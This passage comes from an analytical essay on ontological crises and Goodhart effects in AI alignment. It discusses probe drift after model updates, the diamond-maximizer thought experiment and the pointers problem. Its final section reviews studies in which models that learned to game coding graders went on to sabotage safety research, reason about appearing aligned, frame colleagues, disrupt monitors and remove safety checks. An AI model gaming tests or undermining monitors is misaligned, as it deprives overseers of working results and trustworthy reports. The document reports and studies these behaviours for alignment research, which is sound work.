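Armstrong asked why the distinction matters, since insights about one situation may help with the other. Holtman answered that it matters for prevention. One can keep a system from landing out of distribution by improving its environment or by making it detect when the environment leaves the range of its training, but preventing dangerous splintering requires changing the learning system. He agreed that once the trouble has started, the options may be much the same, such as switching the agent off. Armstrong was more interested in what the agent could then do for itself without being switched off.

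Holtman is right about prevention, because the two problems need different measures. A fence would keep red balls out of the orchard, but it would not stop the robot from adopting a model without ripeness. Freezing the robot's model would prevent that change but would not keep the balls out. Armstrong's point still holds once either problem has occurred, because an agent with two conflicting extensions of its reward faces a similar choice whatever caused the conflict.

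Holtman's own preventive measure is to define the reward in terms of features that every later model must keep, namely sensor readings and motor commands. This has a drawback, as goals about the corridor's squares showed, and even these features can lose their meaning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes an agent whose learned model includes its own hardware. In that model, the hardware's predicted behaviour might drive the motors, while the action the agent is considering has no effect. The learning system usually finds a model without this fault if it has a large record of observations, especially one that includes random actions.

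### Whether a neural network's features ever change

Holtman also claims that in many systems, from AIXI to most deep neural networks, F never changes and learning changes only the parameters that represent Q. If so, most trained networks could not change vocabulary, and it would be hard to say that they had ontological crises. He adds that one can describe any system this way by putting all its changes into Q. For instance, the fruit robot could have had features for both ripeness and sugar from the start, and its later discovery would then be a change in probabilities. Armstrong had already answered this point in his post, arguing that one can give such a description only after learning which feature was missing.

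The claim is correct for a network's inputs and outputs. A language model normally has a fixed list of tokens, the pieces of text it reads and writes, and each layer has a fixed number of units. But the concepts a network computes are patterns across those units, and training creates the patterns. If F means the concepts, whether it changes is an empirical question.

The choice of measuring method can determine the result in advance. *From Weights to Features* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a learned dictionary that approximates each activation as a sum of a few features. The dictionary stays frozen as a "fixed coordinate system" while the language model trains further, and a feature's drift is the average size of the change in its value. This method can only measure changes in the values of old features, so a new concept would show up as a combination of them or as an error in the approximation.

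Crosscoders can find new concepts because they learn one dictionary of concepts for several versions of a model. Each concept has a single strength for a given input but a separate direction in each version, and a direction of length zero suggests that the version lacks the concept. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applied crosscoders to versions of a language model from early and late in pretraining. Low-level features faded, while detectors for abstract grammatical categories emerged and grew stronger, even after the model's accuracy had levelled off, so a network's concepts can change without a change in its measured performance.

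Some apparently new concepts are errors of the method. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared a small language model with the version its developers had trained for conversation. The standard crosscoder found 3,176 concepts that seemed to exist only in the chat version. To check them, the researchers scaled each concept's direction to fit the activations of each version as well as possible and took the ratio

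ν = β_base / β_chat.

A concept unique to the chat version should have a ratio near 0, but many of the 3,176 were also present in the original model. A crosscoder with a different training rule made far fewer such mistakes. It still found concepts specific to the chat version, including one for false information and several for different reasons to refuse a request.

### Old probes on new versions

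Even if a concept survives further training, the model may represent it differently afterward. A frozen probe trained on the old version is a good test of this, because it is a function defined on that version's features, much like a utility function defined on an old ontology.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for four safety-related properties on two language models, then updated the models and measured each probe's AUC, the share of positive-negative pairs it ranks correctly. AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases after fine-tuning (a short round of further training), but in only 1% to 3% after weight compression. Probes for private information failed most often (57% of cases), and probes for requests a model should refuse failed least often (8%).

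New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the information was usually still there. Duan also repaired the old probes without any labels by running both versions of each model on the same inputs and fitting a map between their activations. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, though success only required recovering half the lost AUC or raising the AUC above 0.70.

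*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found faster drift in small models still in training, where probes fell to nearly chance accuracy within 1,500 steps. Applying a matrix and a constant shift restored the probes in all nine cases, while a rotation alone corrected about half of the drift. Dingeto also trained models with an objective that destroyed information, and even new probes lost accuracy on those models. This suggests that the concepts in the other models had moved rather than disappeared.

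Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, reports more stability. In later versions of four language models, the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the AUC of the old probes changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. This conflicts less with Duan's results than it seems to, because Tsatsos used the same set of prompts as Duan's most stable probe. On other prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, because they had partly learned to detect how harmful a request sounds rather than whether it is harmful.

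A probe can also fail in use while ranking prompts about as well as before. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set a threshold so that a probe flagged about 1% of harmless prompts. In the worst case, updating the underlying model raised that rate from 1.01% to 15.12%, although no AUC in their main comparison changed by more than 0.0058. De Blanc's map had a similar flaw when it kept the squares of the corridor in the right order but changed the differences in utility between them.

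### How close this comes to an ontological crisis

Duan and Dingeto's repairs are simple translation maps, which is good news for anyone who worries that further training will leave an old goal without a meaning. But the conditions were favourable, because each new network was made by training the old one further, the researchers could run both on the same inputs, and they had labels to check the result. A map of this kind can be used to find a concept that has moved, but not to settle what the concept should cover after it has split into several.

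The meaning of a direction in a language model can change during a conversation, without any change to the model's parameters. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction that separated factual from non-factual answers. They then replayed a conversation in which an AI discusses its own consciousness. By the end, factual answers to questions on that topic scored as less factual along this direction than false ones, while basic science questions kept roughly their old scores. This fits neither half of Holtman's distinction well, because the conversation happened to the model but changed how a direction inside it relates to a concept.

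Laubrock's results on negation come closest to Armstrong's red cubes. A probe learned to identify true statements from simple examples that place a city in a country. Such a statement is true exactly when the city and country belong together, but adding "not" reverses this. In two models without post-training, the probe ranked only about 18% and 16% of pairs of negated statements correctly, as expected if it tracked whether the city and country belong together and ignored the "not". After the models were fine-tuned, a probe trained on the same simple statements ranked 69% and 98% of the pairs correctly.

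Both models represented the truth of the negated statements, since a probe trained directly on those statements made no errors. Fine-tuning changed which of the two concepts a probe learned from the simple examples. A designer who defined a reward as "whatever this probe measures" would have got a different reward after fine-tuning, even with the same procedure and examples. Still, a negated statement about a city is either true or false, so the designer could tell which version of the reward was right.

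In all these experiments, the reference to an old concept was in an external probe that researchers had attached to the network. An ontological crisis in a trained network would require a goal inside the network that depends on such a concept. To demonstrate one, researchers would have to locate that goal, change the concept through further training, and observe what the agent then pursued.

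## A diamond maker discovers nuclear physics

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asks how to specify an agent that makes as much diamond as is physically possible. In this thought experiment, the designers write the goal by hand, which avoids the difficulty of finding a goal inside a trained network. The agent's picture of matter changes and it optimizes as hard as it can, so the case combines a vocabulary change with the pressure that produces Goodhart effects.

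### Why diamond looks like an easy goal

Yudkowsky chose diamond as the goal because it is easier to define than human values, which an AI might fail to pursue simply because they are complicated and nobody managed to write them down. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to (sharing electrons with) exactly four other carbon atoms. The agent has unlimited computing power. In the easiest version of the problem, nothing in the world can interfere with the agent's computer, and there are no other agents like it.

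The definition has a small flaw even in ordinary chemistry. Neopentane, a gas at room temperature, has five carbon atoms per molecule, and one of them is bound to the other four. A fifth of the carbon in neopentane would count as diamond. But nearly every atom in a large diamond counts, so an agent with a limited supply of carbon would still do best by making diamond.

*Ontology identification*, a tutorial on the same problem, separates two more serious gaps in the designers' knowledge. They may not know what carbon atoms are ultimately made of (the territory), and they may not know where the agent's model represents carbon (the map). To find where, they could show the agent graphite and diamonds through a camera and note which parts of the model respond. But they would have to start again if the agent then reorganized its model to save computation. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*,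 an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, predicts that designers will meet this kind of change long before an agent discovers new physics. The probes that stopped working after fine-tuning had a mild form of this problem.

### Attempts to write the goal down

The Arbital article starts with AIXI, the theoretical agent that maximizes its reward signal. AIXI's hypotheses are computer programs that take its actions as input and predict its sensor readings. The best predictor presumably contains some representation of the world, but there is no general rule for reading the number of diamonds out of an arbitrary program. One successful program might even simulate another universe, in which an advanced civilization works out the predictions. Designers understand only the predicted sensor readings, so they could at most ask for camera images of diamonds. The agent could fake those,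 just as the corridor agent could fake its right-end reading.

The next attempt restricts the hypotheses to ones that designers can read. Suppose the designers know the chemistry of 1900 but no nuclear physics. They build "AIXI-atomic", which considers only universes made of classical atoms. Its model represents a carbon atom as an object of type 6 with a list of the atoms bound to it. The utility function counts the type-6 objects whose list contains exactly four other type-6 objects. The article sets aside the problems that classical physics gets some everyday phenomena wrong and that a list of atoms does not show which of them make up the agent's camera.

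The goal is now exactly defined in every universe the agent can represent, but the real universe is not one of them. When experiments reveal nuclei, the agent's simplest remaining explanation is that an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, simulates nuclear physics and feeds the results to the camera. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the outer world that contains this computer, and it is hard to predict what it would do in ours. Like the corridor agent that believed in a slow square, it always has a well-defined goal, but that goal is no longer connected to what the designers meant.

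Letting the agent consider other kinds of physics does not help if its utility function returns zero wherever it finds no type-6 objects. Let ε be the probability that the agent still gives to classical universes, and D the amount of diamond. The expected utility of an action a is

EU(a) = (1 − ε) × 0 + ε × E[D | a, classical atoms].

Since ε multiplies every action's score equally, it doesn't affect which action scores highest. With ε = 10⁻³⁰, the agent acts exactly as if it were certain that the universe is classical. In the article's metaphor, it cares only about diamonds made of fundamental carbon.

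A person would conclude that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons, together with its electrons. Arbital calls getting an agent to do this the utility rebinding problem and reports that nobody has even a candidate formula. That is slightly too pessimistic, since de Blanc had already proposed one for small finite models.

Several other suggestions would locate diamond indirectly. One is to write every hypothesis as a causal model, so that a goal can refer to "the cause of this picture". Such models can still explain any computable pattern of readings. But the simplest causal model of the world might simulate some other program, again leaving the designers with a model they could not read.

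Designers could also search each new model for anything that fits a description of carbon. To write the description, they would have to guess how a future model will represent matter and decide which properties to include. The tutorial's version specifies six electrons, six protons and six neutrons, which excludes carbon-13, an isotope with seven neutrons that makes up about 1% of natural carbon. *Diamond maximizer* allows any number of neutrons.

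A third suggestion is to label some pictures as diamonds and define the goal as whatever caused them. But the causes of a picture include the light, the stone, the geological pressure that formed the stone, and the laws of physics. Several sets of pictures might narrow down the intended cause, but the resulting concept would still have to pick out diamonds when an agent was maximizing it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, identified the risk that a distant superintelligence could run so many simulations of the agent that the most probable cause of the agent's readings would be the simulator.

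Realistic agents would use several levels of description at once, such as wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry. If the goal referred to "hard sparkly stuff" at a high level, the lower levels could perhaps change without affecting the goal. When Arbital's article appeared, nobody had a theory of probability for such multi-level models, even assuming unlimited computing power.

Finally, an agent in doubt could ask its programmers, but it would first have to find them. If its definition of a programmer mentions carbon atoms, it can no longer identify them once a discovery removes carbon from its model. Christiano objected in the article's comments that an AI that had learned from experience what a programmer is could use the same method to learn it again under the new physics. He considered the whole difficulty an artefact of the example, because diamond is so simple that people are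 tempted to write the goal directly into a model.

His objection is convincing for the concept "programmer", since new physics creates few borderline cases. It is weaker when the original examples left a question open. An agent that relearns "carbon" from the same samples will again form some category, but the samples cannot determine whether that category should include a kind of atom that none of them contained.

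### The question that isotopes raise

Suppose the agent gets past these obstacles and matches its old type-6 objects to nuclei with six protons. It finds that such nuclei come in several kinds, called isotopes, which differ in their number of neutrons. Carbon-14, which has eight neutrons, forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but is heavier and slowly decays into nitrogen. The old utility function had no feature for neutrons, so it does not determine whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts.

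Chemists once had to answer a similar question. In 1869 Dmitri Mendeleev treated atomic weight as belonging to the element carbon, rather than to coal or diamond (quoted in Weisberg, Needham and Hendry, *Notes to Philosophy of Chemistry*). Around 1913 Frederick Soddy concluded that several substances with different atomic weights were chemically the same element. Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms* notes that this was a significant departure from John Dalton's view that all atoms of an element are alike.

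Chemists could have kept atomic weight as the test of an element, but the results would have been absurd. In 1916 Friedrich Paneth imagined a chemist who mixes lead of atomic weight 207.2 with lead of atomic weight 206.0 and obtains a sample of weight 206.6. By the old test, the chemist has made a new element out of two others. An agent trying to create as many elements as possible could keep mixing lead in different proportions indefinitely.

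Chemists instead came to define an element by its number of protons. The philosopher Brad Wray argued that this was a scientific revolution because the set of things called elements changed. Scerri (2022), in *A new response to Wray and an attempt to widen the conversation*, disagrees, arguing that the periodic table survived and that everything made sense once chemists looked at the protons instead of the whole atom.

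If Scerri is right, some changes of vocabulary have an easy and natural resolution. But chemists had a purpose that favoured grouping isotopes together, since bonding depends on the charge of the nucleus and hardly at all on the neutrons. Archaeologists who date wood by its carbon-14 have good reason to keep isotopes apart. The diamond agent has no purpose beyond its utility function, which includes neither consideration.

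Arbital compares the isotopes to chimpanzees. Someone who values persons may learn that minds are made of parts, and then meet an animal that has only some of them. If they redefine "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities, they implicitly decide how much chimpanzees matter.

### From several meanings to a bad one

An agent that only counted the diamonds in a museum would still need to know whether carbon-14 is carbon. As in the corridor, the new model alone creates the ambiguity. A Goodhart effect can occur only afterwards, when the agent adopts some meaning of "diamond" and starts to maximize it. Whether one does occur depends on the meaning:

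| Meaning the agent adopts | How it treats a large natural diamond | What maximizing it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Six protons, any number of neutrons | Counts nearly every atom | Diamond |
| Six protons and six neutrons | Counts about 95% of the atoms | Diamond of pure carbon-12 |
| Any atom bound to four of its own kind | Counts nearly every atom | Silicon crystals, if silicon is easier to get |
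| Whatever causes pictures like those labelled "diamond" | Counts the stone | The cheapest sparkly stone, or a screen |

The figure is 95% because an atom counts only if it and its four neighbours are all carbon-12, and 0.989⁵ is about 0.95. Designers who wanted all isotopes to count would lose little if the agent adopted this narrower meaning. The agent would sort its carbon, discard about 1%, and build diamonds that satisfy both definitions. Its answer to the ontological crisis would be debatable, but optimizing for that answer would do almost no further damage.

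Silicon is a worse case because it crystallizes in the same pattern as diamond, and Arbital lists "things that are bound to four similar things" among the possible ways of identifying diamond. The rule would work in a jeweller's shop, but the Earth's crust contains far more silicon than carbon, so an agent that maximized the amount of material fitting the rule might fill the world with silicon. This failure is a Goodhart effect, and the labelled pictures have a similar one, since cubic zirconia also sparkles.

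The designers could have caught the silicon error by checking the new rule against the old model, where silicon was a separate type of atom with a utility of zero. They could not use the same check to decide whether carbon-14 should count, because the old model could not distinguish it from other carbon.

Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* explains why a strong optimizer tends to find such errors. Suppose five actions are each worth $10, and the agent's estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. Five other actions each lose $20, but the estimates for them have a standard deviation of $100. The agent will choose one of the losing actions about nine times in ten, because the highest estimate is usually one of the wildly wrong ones. After a vocabulary change, a translated goal is least reliable for states that the old model could not describe, so a maximizer is most likely to find an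 undeserved high score among those states.

Treating its current goal as an estimate would help the agent, but only to a limited extent. The article distinguishes the true values V, the formal target T that the designers specified, and the agent's current estimate U of that target. Learning brings U closer to T but does not close a gap between T and V. In the article's example, designers define human values by reference to the brain. At first, the AI is unsure what brains want, so it listens to people's objections. Later it scans a brain, concludes that under the formula it should give everyone heroin, and no longer has a reason to listen to objections.

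### A concept that only the human has

The diamond agent revises its own model of matter, but two agents can also describe the world in different terms without either one changing. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, by Abram Demski (2021), illustrates this with an AI that people ask to cure depression. People talk about depression as one hidden condition that causes many symptoms, while many psychologists believe it is a set of phenomena that reinforce one another. Demski imagines people who cannot grasp this more detailed view, and an AI whose model contains all the linked phenomena but no variable called "depression".

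A hypothetical patient has four symptoms (poor sleep, low mood, tiredness and lack of concentration), each with a severity of 6 out of 10. One treatment would bring them to 0, 5, 5 and 5, and another would bring all four to 4. The first gives a lower average severity, 3.75 against 4, but leaves three symptoms at 5 or above, while the second leaves none. The AI would have to decide whether "depression" means the average severity or the number of symptoms at 5 or above. If the symptoms always rose and fell together, these two measures would never rank two patients in opposite orders, so nobody would have needed to say which one "depression" meant.

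The example rests on a claim by John Wentworth, whose *The Pointers Problem* (2020) is the best-known statement of the problem. He argues that human values are a function of latent variables, the things a person's model infers rather than observes. People care about trees, cars and other people's happiness, which are not sensor readings. They also care about the true state of these things, so someone who wants a friend to be happy would not be satisfied with a convincing fake smile.

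This leaves an AI with two bad options. If it evaluates its actions with the person's model, it inherits that model's mistakes, and the model may be unable to represent some of the actions at all, as a medieval farmer's model could not represent genetic engineering. If it uses its own better model, the inputs to the person's values may be missing. Wentworth thinks there is hope in some cases. Trees form a pattern that a very different mind could also discover, because examining one tree helps to predict others, while ghosts probably correspond to nothing.

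Demski distinguishes this ontology mismatch from several problems that people confuse with it. He treats Goodhart's law as a background assumption that explains why precision matters, and finding what a concept refers to as a separate problem.

Identifiability is the difficulty of inferring values from behaviour. Stuart Armstrong showed that a preference for simple explanations does not solve it and can yield the opposite of the right values. A person who always picks the best action for a goal U behaves like one who always picks the worst action for −U. In the depression example, a patient who avoids treatment may want to recover and be choosing badly, or may not want treatment. An AI could determine which is true and still lack a variable for depression.

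Manipulation can remain a problem even after the AI has learned people's values and translated them. If the AI is still uncertain about what people want, it may have an incentive to change their values to ones that are easier to satisfy. A careless response to an ontology mismatch makes this worse. For example, an AI with no concept of depression might adopt the goal of convincing people that depression has been cured, because it can represent their beliefs.

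Demski also lists people's inability to evaluate complicated options well and the difficulty of describing human values briefly enough to give them to a machine.

Wentworth suggests finding the most faithful translation between the two models. Demski thinks this is close but not quite right, because there may be no good translation, and an AI should then fail gracefully instead of acting on the least bad one. He would rather the AI use models that, according to human beliefs, track the things people care about. A patient can trust a distinguished psychiatrist to judge the severity of their depression better than the patient can. The AI's estimates should likewise correlate with what people regard as the truth. An AI that aimed to match people's own estimates could do so by deceiving them.

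### How two minds differ from one

A reviewer of Wentworth's post observed that its problem closely resembles de Blanc's, except that de Blanc describes one agent changing its ontology and Wentworth describes a translation from a user to an AI. This difference matters in practice because depressed patients, like the grower in the orchard, can still apply their old concept, whereas the diamond agent may have discarded the only model in which its goal made sense. However, an AI that depends on people's reactions can manipulate those people, a risk that doesn't arise for the diamond agent because it works alone.

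The reviewer also proposed a way to define a goal for someone whose beliefs are still developing. The goal is a reward over an ontology chosen to leave much about the world open. Each detailed hypothesis comes with a map ι from its states to that ontology, which carries the reward over to those states, as φ did in the corridor. For example, a person could value health without committing to any theory of disease.

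If the AI adopts the person's hypotheses along with their goal, it is not obvious how it could do better than the person. The reviewer answers that the AI has different sensors and actions, including access to a computer, which in effect give it a richer set of hypotheses. The proposal makes rebinding systematic, but somebody still has to decide whether ι maps a carbon-14 atom to "carbon".

### When the human's own concept fails

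Asking people works only if they know the answer. Wentworth's example of a value with no object is a person who wants ghosts to be happy. Learning that there are no ghosts seems harmless here, because nobody then needs to look after them. Demski therefore changes the example so that almost everyone you know tries to please the ghosts of their ancestors, and you justify honesty, diligence and not murdering your relatives as ways to please the ghosts. When you learn that there are no ghosts, you lose that justification.

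Demski describes three possible reactions. You might drop the ghost explanations and keep the values. You might drop every value that you had explained by ghosts, leaving pleasure, beauty and a little dancing. Or you might try to work out which values you would have held anyway and which the belief had distorted. An AI that could predict your reaction still could not determine what to do if you did not trust that reaction. He concludes that you would need philosophical help to decide how to update.

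One commenter doubted that people are so fragile, arguing that few of a person's motives depend on whether "the ghosts are happy". Most would work as before, and the person would still protect their family. This is probably true of many beliefs, but it does not cover the values that did depend on ghosts. Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, thought a small example was enough. If people light incense for ghosts, one can model them as caring about ghosts, about fitting in, or about the smell. Once there are no ghosts, these models imply different answers about whether to keep lighting it.

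The carbon case is easier in one respect, because carbon atoms turned out to have parts, while ghosts turned out not to exist. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* recommends treating these two kinds of case differently. If heat turns out to consist of moving particles, someone who valued heat should by default value that motion. But someone who had come to value caloric, the fluid people once believed heat to be, should go back to the feelings about warmth that came before the theory rather than look for the most similar fluid.

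The article recommends this but does not claim that logic requires it. An agent that stops caring about heat and one that values moving particles are both consistent, and neither would want to become the other. Requiring consistency therefore does not determine which of them a confused agent should become.

### Whether there is a true value to diverge from

Goodhart's law is about the gap between a proxy U and a true value V, and the ghost example suggests that people may have no V. Steiner argues in a series of posts that this is normally the case. To infer what someone wants, an observer has to decide which physical system counts as the person, what to do when the person wants different things at different times, and how to extend their preferences to new situations. Different reasonable decisions give different values. In the last post, *Goodhart: Endgame*, he concludes that we can compare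 inferred values only with other inferred values.

A commenter replied that Steiner had shown only that V is hard to find, not that it does not exist. The commenter also argued that Goodhart's law works like an impossibility result, which gets stronger when it concedes more to the other side. If optimizing a proxy is dangerous even when a true value exists, then the absence of one should not make anyone feel safer. The commenter allowed that the difficulty might then become different instead of worse. Steiner answered that he was mainly attacking the habit of judging an AI by comparing its results with people's "actual" utility function, and that the hard question is how to define misalignment without such a standard.

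The first reply doesn't settle whether humans have a unique V. In the diamond case we know the answer, because the designers wrote down the whole utility function and it contains nothing about neutrons. If the designers also had no opinion about neutrons, V is undefined for carbon-14, whatever is true of human values in general.

The second reply can be tested by listing the ways of completing V that the designers would accept. Suppose there are two, one that counts all isotopes and one that counts only carbon-12:

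| What the agent makes | Value if all isotopes count | Value if only carbon-12 counts |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond of carbon-12 | Full | Full |
| Silicon crystal | None | None |
| Diamond of carbon-14 | Full | None |

If the agent makes silicon because its proxy scores silicon highly, the result is bad on either completion. This is a Goodhart effect even though V is not unique, so the commenter is right that the danger does not depend on a single true value. The two completions differ on carbon-14 diamonds, so U − V has no definite value for them, and the designers cannot call a warehouse full of them an error of optimization until they have decided what they want. Steiner is right about these cases. The impossibility argument does not apply to them because it concerns the distance from a target, and no target exists here.

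The absence of a unique V can make the designers' task easier. Almost any AI would slightly miss a single exact V, and optimization might magnify the miss, but if several completions are acceptable, the AI only has to satisfy one of them. This makes Steiner more hopeful than most people who invoke Goodhart's law. He describes the aim as landing somewhere in a "fuzzy blob" of values that one could reasonably attribute to people. He also counts it as a failure in itself if an AI pushes the world into states where the idea of human preferences breaks down, and that judgment requires no V for those states.

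One might try to restore V by defining it as whatever the designers would decide after careful thought. That would work for carbon-14 if all reasonable ways of thinking led to the same decision. It might fail for the believers in ghosts, because their conclusion may depend on which of their old values they use to judge the others. *Implications of automated ontology identification* raises a related puzzle about methods that would find a human concept in an AI's model from a limited set of examples. If the concept's boundary depends on human values and the examples contain only answers to factual questions, the information about values must have come from somewhere else. A commenter suggested that it came from the assumption that a true boundary exists.

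The two acceptable completions of "diamond" were easy to list because both use the vocabulary of protons and neutrons. But the completions of "depression" or "what my ancestors would have wanted" may come from people and machines that do not share a vocabulary. Steiner lists this among his unsolved problems and asks how an AI could represent human preferences in a way that allows comparison across ontologies.

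## Cheating on coding tasks spreads to other behaviour

For the diamond maker, a Goodhart effect could follow a change of vocabulary. A Goodhart effect can also come first and lead to a misgeneralization, with no change of vocabulary. The best-studied cases are language models that learn to write programs. A grader runs tests on each program, and passing them is a proxy for what the developers want, a working program. A model can sometimes pass by interfering with the tests or by fitting its answer to them, which researchers call reward hacking. Some models that learned to do this went on to deceive people and sabotage work where there were no tests to pass.

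### What rose along with the cheating

The main evidence comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. "Emergent misalignment" means broad misbehaviour that follows from narrow training. Earlier experiments produced it by fine-tuning models on examples of insecure code or bad advice, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues used reinforcement learning.

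The researchers started with a model that had only been pretrained and told it about a few ways to exploit coding graders. Depending on the version of the experiment, they did this through synthetic documents, such as invented articles, or in the prompt. They then trained the model on real coding tasks from Anthropic's training, chosen because the exploits worked on them, and measured its behaviour with six tests of misalignment.

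As the model learned to exploit the graders, its scores on the misalignment tests rose. When the researchers had it work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, it reasoned privately about how to appear aligned in about half of its answers. It also cooperated with malicious actors, although training had not rewarded any of these behaviours.

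After ordinary safety training on chat-style requests, the model behaved well in tests that resembled chats but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent with tools. Three other measures were more effective: preventing the exploits, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, which adds a line to the training prompt presenting the exploits as acceptable. With inoculation prompting, the model still exploited the graders more than 99% of the time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

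### Two failures in sequence

The first failure, inside the coding tasks, is a Goodhart effect. Training selects for the grader's score, and the score stops tracking whether the program works. Answer quality declines in a similar way when training optimizes a reward model too hard. Developers can detect the failure by running the program on inputs the grader did not use.

The second failure involves behaviour that the grader does not score. Sabotaging a research project does not help a model pass a coding test, so optimizing the proxy cannot directly explain it. But a model might learn to use certain tricks on certain tasks, pursue any visible score, or generally disregard what people want, and each of these dispositions would have earned the same reward in training. The grader's scores could not distinguish between them, just as the CoinRun levels could not distinguish the goal of getting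 the coin from the goal of reaching the end of the level.

This does not quite fit Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization, which requires correct training feedback, because the feedback here rewarded cheating. It resembles CoinRun only in how the learned behaviour extends to new situations. It is also unclear whether the model learned a goal at all.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, compares two copies of a model from the o3-mini family, trained on the same kinds of programming task. The copy trained with a weak grader was cheating about 80% of the time by the end of training, while the copy trained with a strict grader almost never tried to cheat. Both scored 0% on the main test of misalignment. However, the cheating copy more often gave confident answers that would have required tools it did not have, and more often removed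 safety checks that stood in the way of its task. A test for blatant malice alone can therefore miss the spread of cheating to other behaviour.

### Replications on open models

At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated Anthropic's experiment with four open models, two Olmo and two GPT-OSS, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They built programming tasks with three known weaknesses. When the prompt described how to exploit the weaknesses but asked the model not to, all four models learned to exploit them under most training settings. When the models learned about the exploits only from about 70,000 synthetic documents, only the Olmo models learned to cheat.

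The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. These are the results for the four runs in which models learned to cheat from documents alone:

| Model and run | Average over six misalignment tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

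In the first run, the test about framing a colleague contributes 65/6, or 10.8, of the 12.8 points. Without that test, the averages for the four runs fall to between 2.4% and 4.2%. The result depends so heavily on one scenario that "broad" is a generous description of the misalignment.

To check whether cheating caused the misalignment, Golechha and colleagues also trained a control version of each model on the same tasks with the exploits disabled. The larger Olmo model was clearly more misaligned than its control. The difference was less clear for the smaller one, because its control had also become slightly more misaligned. In two of the four models, training on the documents increased misalignment before reinforcement learning began, which had not happened in Anthropic's experiment.

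Other researchers left out the documents and trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, by reinforcement learning alone on a more varied set of tasks. Both learned to cheat and sometimes did so in unfamiliar environments. Training made essentially no difference to their results on the six misalignment tests. Both models can develop emergent misalignment when fine-tuned on bad examples, so they are not immune to it. Learning to cheat therefore leads to wider misbehaviour only in some cases, and nobody has yet identified the conditions.

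### Permission in the training prompt

Inoculation prompting targets the second failure. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested a version for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. They took examples of an unwanted behaviour, added an instruction asking for that behaviour, trained a model on them, and then ran the trained model without the instruction. In one experiment, every training example was a program written only to pass the visible test. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the trained model solved more problems correctly than it had before training.

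Inoculation uses the ambiguity that caused the trouble in CoinRun. The instruction and the exploit always appear together in training, so "cheat when the prompt asks for it" and "always cheat" fit the examples equally well. The two rules lead to different behaviour once the developers remove the instruction, and inoculation works if training has favoured the first rule.

A simple calculation suggests why it might. Suppose a model writes either an honest program or a rigged one, and p is the probability of the rigged one. Training on a rigged example raises the log-odds of rigging in proportion to 1 − p. If p is 0.01 without an instruction, this factor is 0.99. If the instruction raises p to 0.9, the factor falls to 0.1, so training changes the model less because it was already likely to do what the example shows.

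This fits the finding that the instructions that best elicited a behaviour before training usually suppressed it best afterwards. Wichers and colleagues found correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases they examined. In the fifth, the untrained model did not follow the instructions, so there was nothing to correlate. Instructions on unrelated subjects, such as avoiding a particular programming language, worked much worse. The method can also be sensitive to wording. Changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made one prompt far less effective.

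In these fine-tuning experiments, the unwanted behaviour itself became rarer. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models exploited a loophole almost every time with the inoculation prompt and almost never without it. In Anthropic's study, by contrast, the cheating continued but sabotage and deception declined. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, report that Anthropic has since used inoculation prompting in high-risk parts of the training of Claude Opus 4.6. They also cite work by Wong and colleagues in which it gave only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

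### Cheating or following instructions

One reading of Anthropic's result is that a model generalizes from how it classifies its own act. An exploit that nobody has permitted is cheating, and in pretraining text cheating tends to appear alongside dishonesty and contempt for rules, so reinforcing the exploit may strengthen those traits too. If the prompt permits the exploit, the same act counts as following instructions, which tends to appear alongside better behaviour.

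The strongest evidence for this reading is that the permission changed the model's other behaviour even though the exploit and its reward stayed the same. Golechha and colleagues offer a weaker hint. Some of their models planned an honest solution in their written reasoning and then cheated. This happened more often in runs with a larger penalty for moving away from the starting model, and those runs showed less misbehaviour beyond the coding tasks. They suspect that these models had memorized the exploit without reasoning about it. A model that does not represent its act as cheating would have less to generalize from, though only a few runs support this.

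Other results don't fit this interpretation well. When Golechha and colleagues tried inoculation, with a single run per prompt, misalignment on the two most sensitive tests was highest with the inoculation prompts. In the experiment without documents, GPT-OSS 120B often wrote "let's cheat" before an exploit, so it was classing its behaviour as cheating, which is supposedly harmful, yet it did not become broadly misaligned. When the researchers added a prompt partway through training that condemned reward hacking as evil, the model kept cheating and its scores on the misalignment tests hardly changed. One suggested explanation is that newer models have read about many coding assistants that cheat without being malicious, so cheating no longer has the same associations for them.

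A rival account is that inoculated models still behave badly, but only when a cue is present. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes versions of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". They seemed better in the standard evaluation but misbehaved under several other system prompts, including a benign one.

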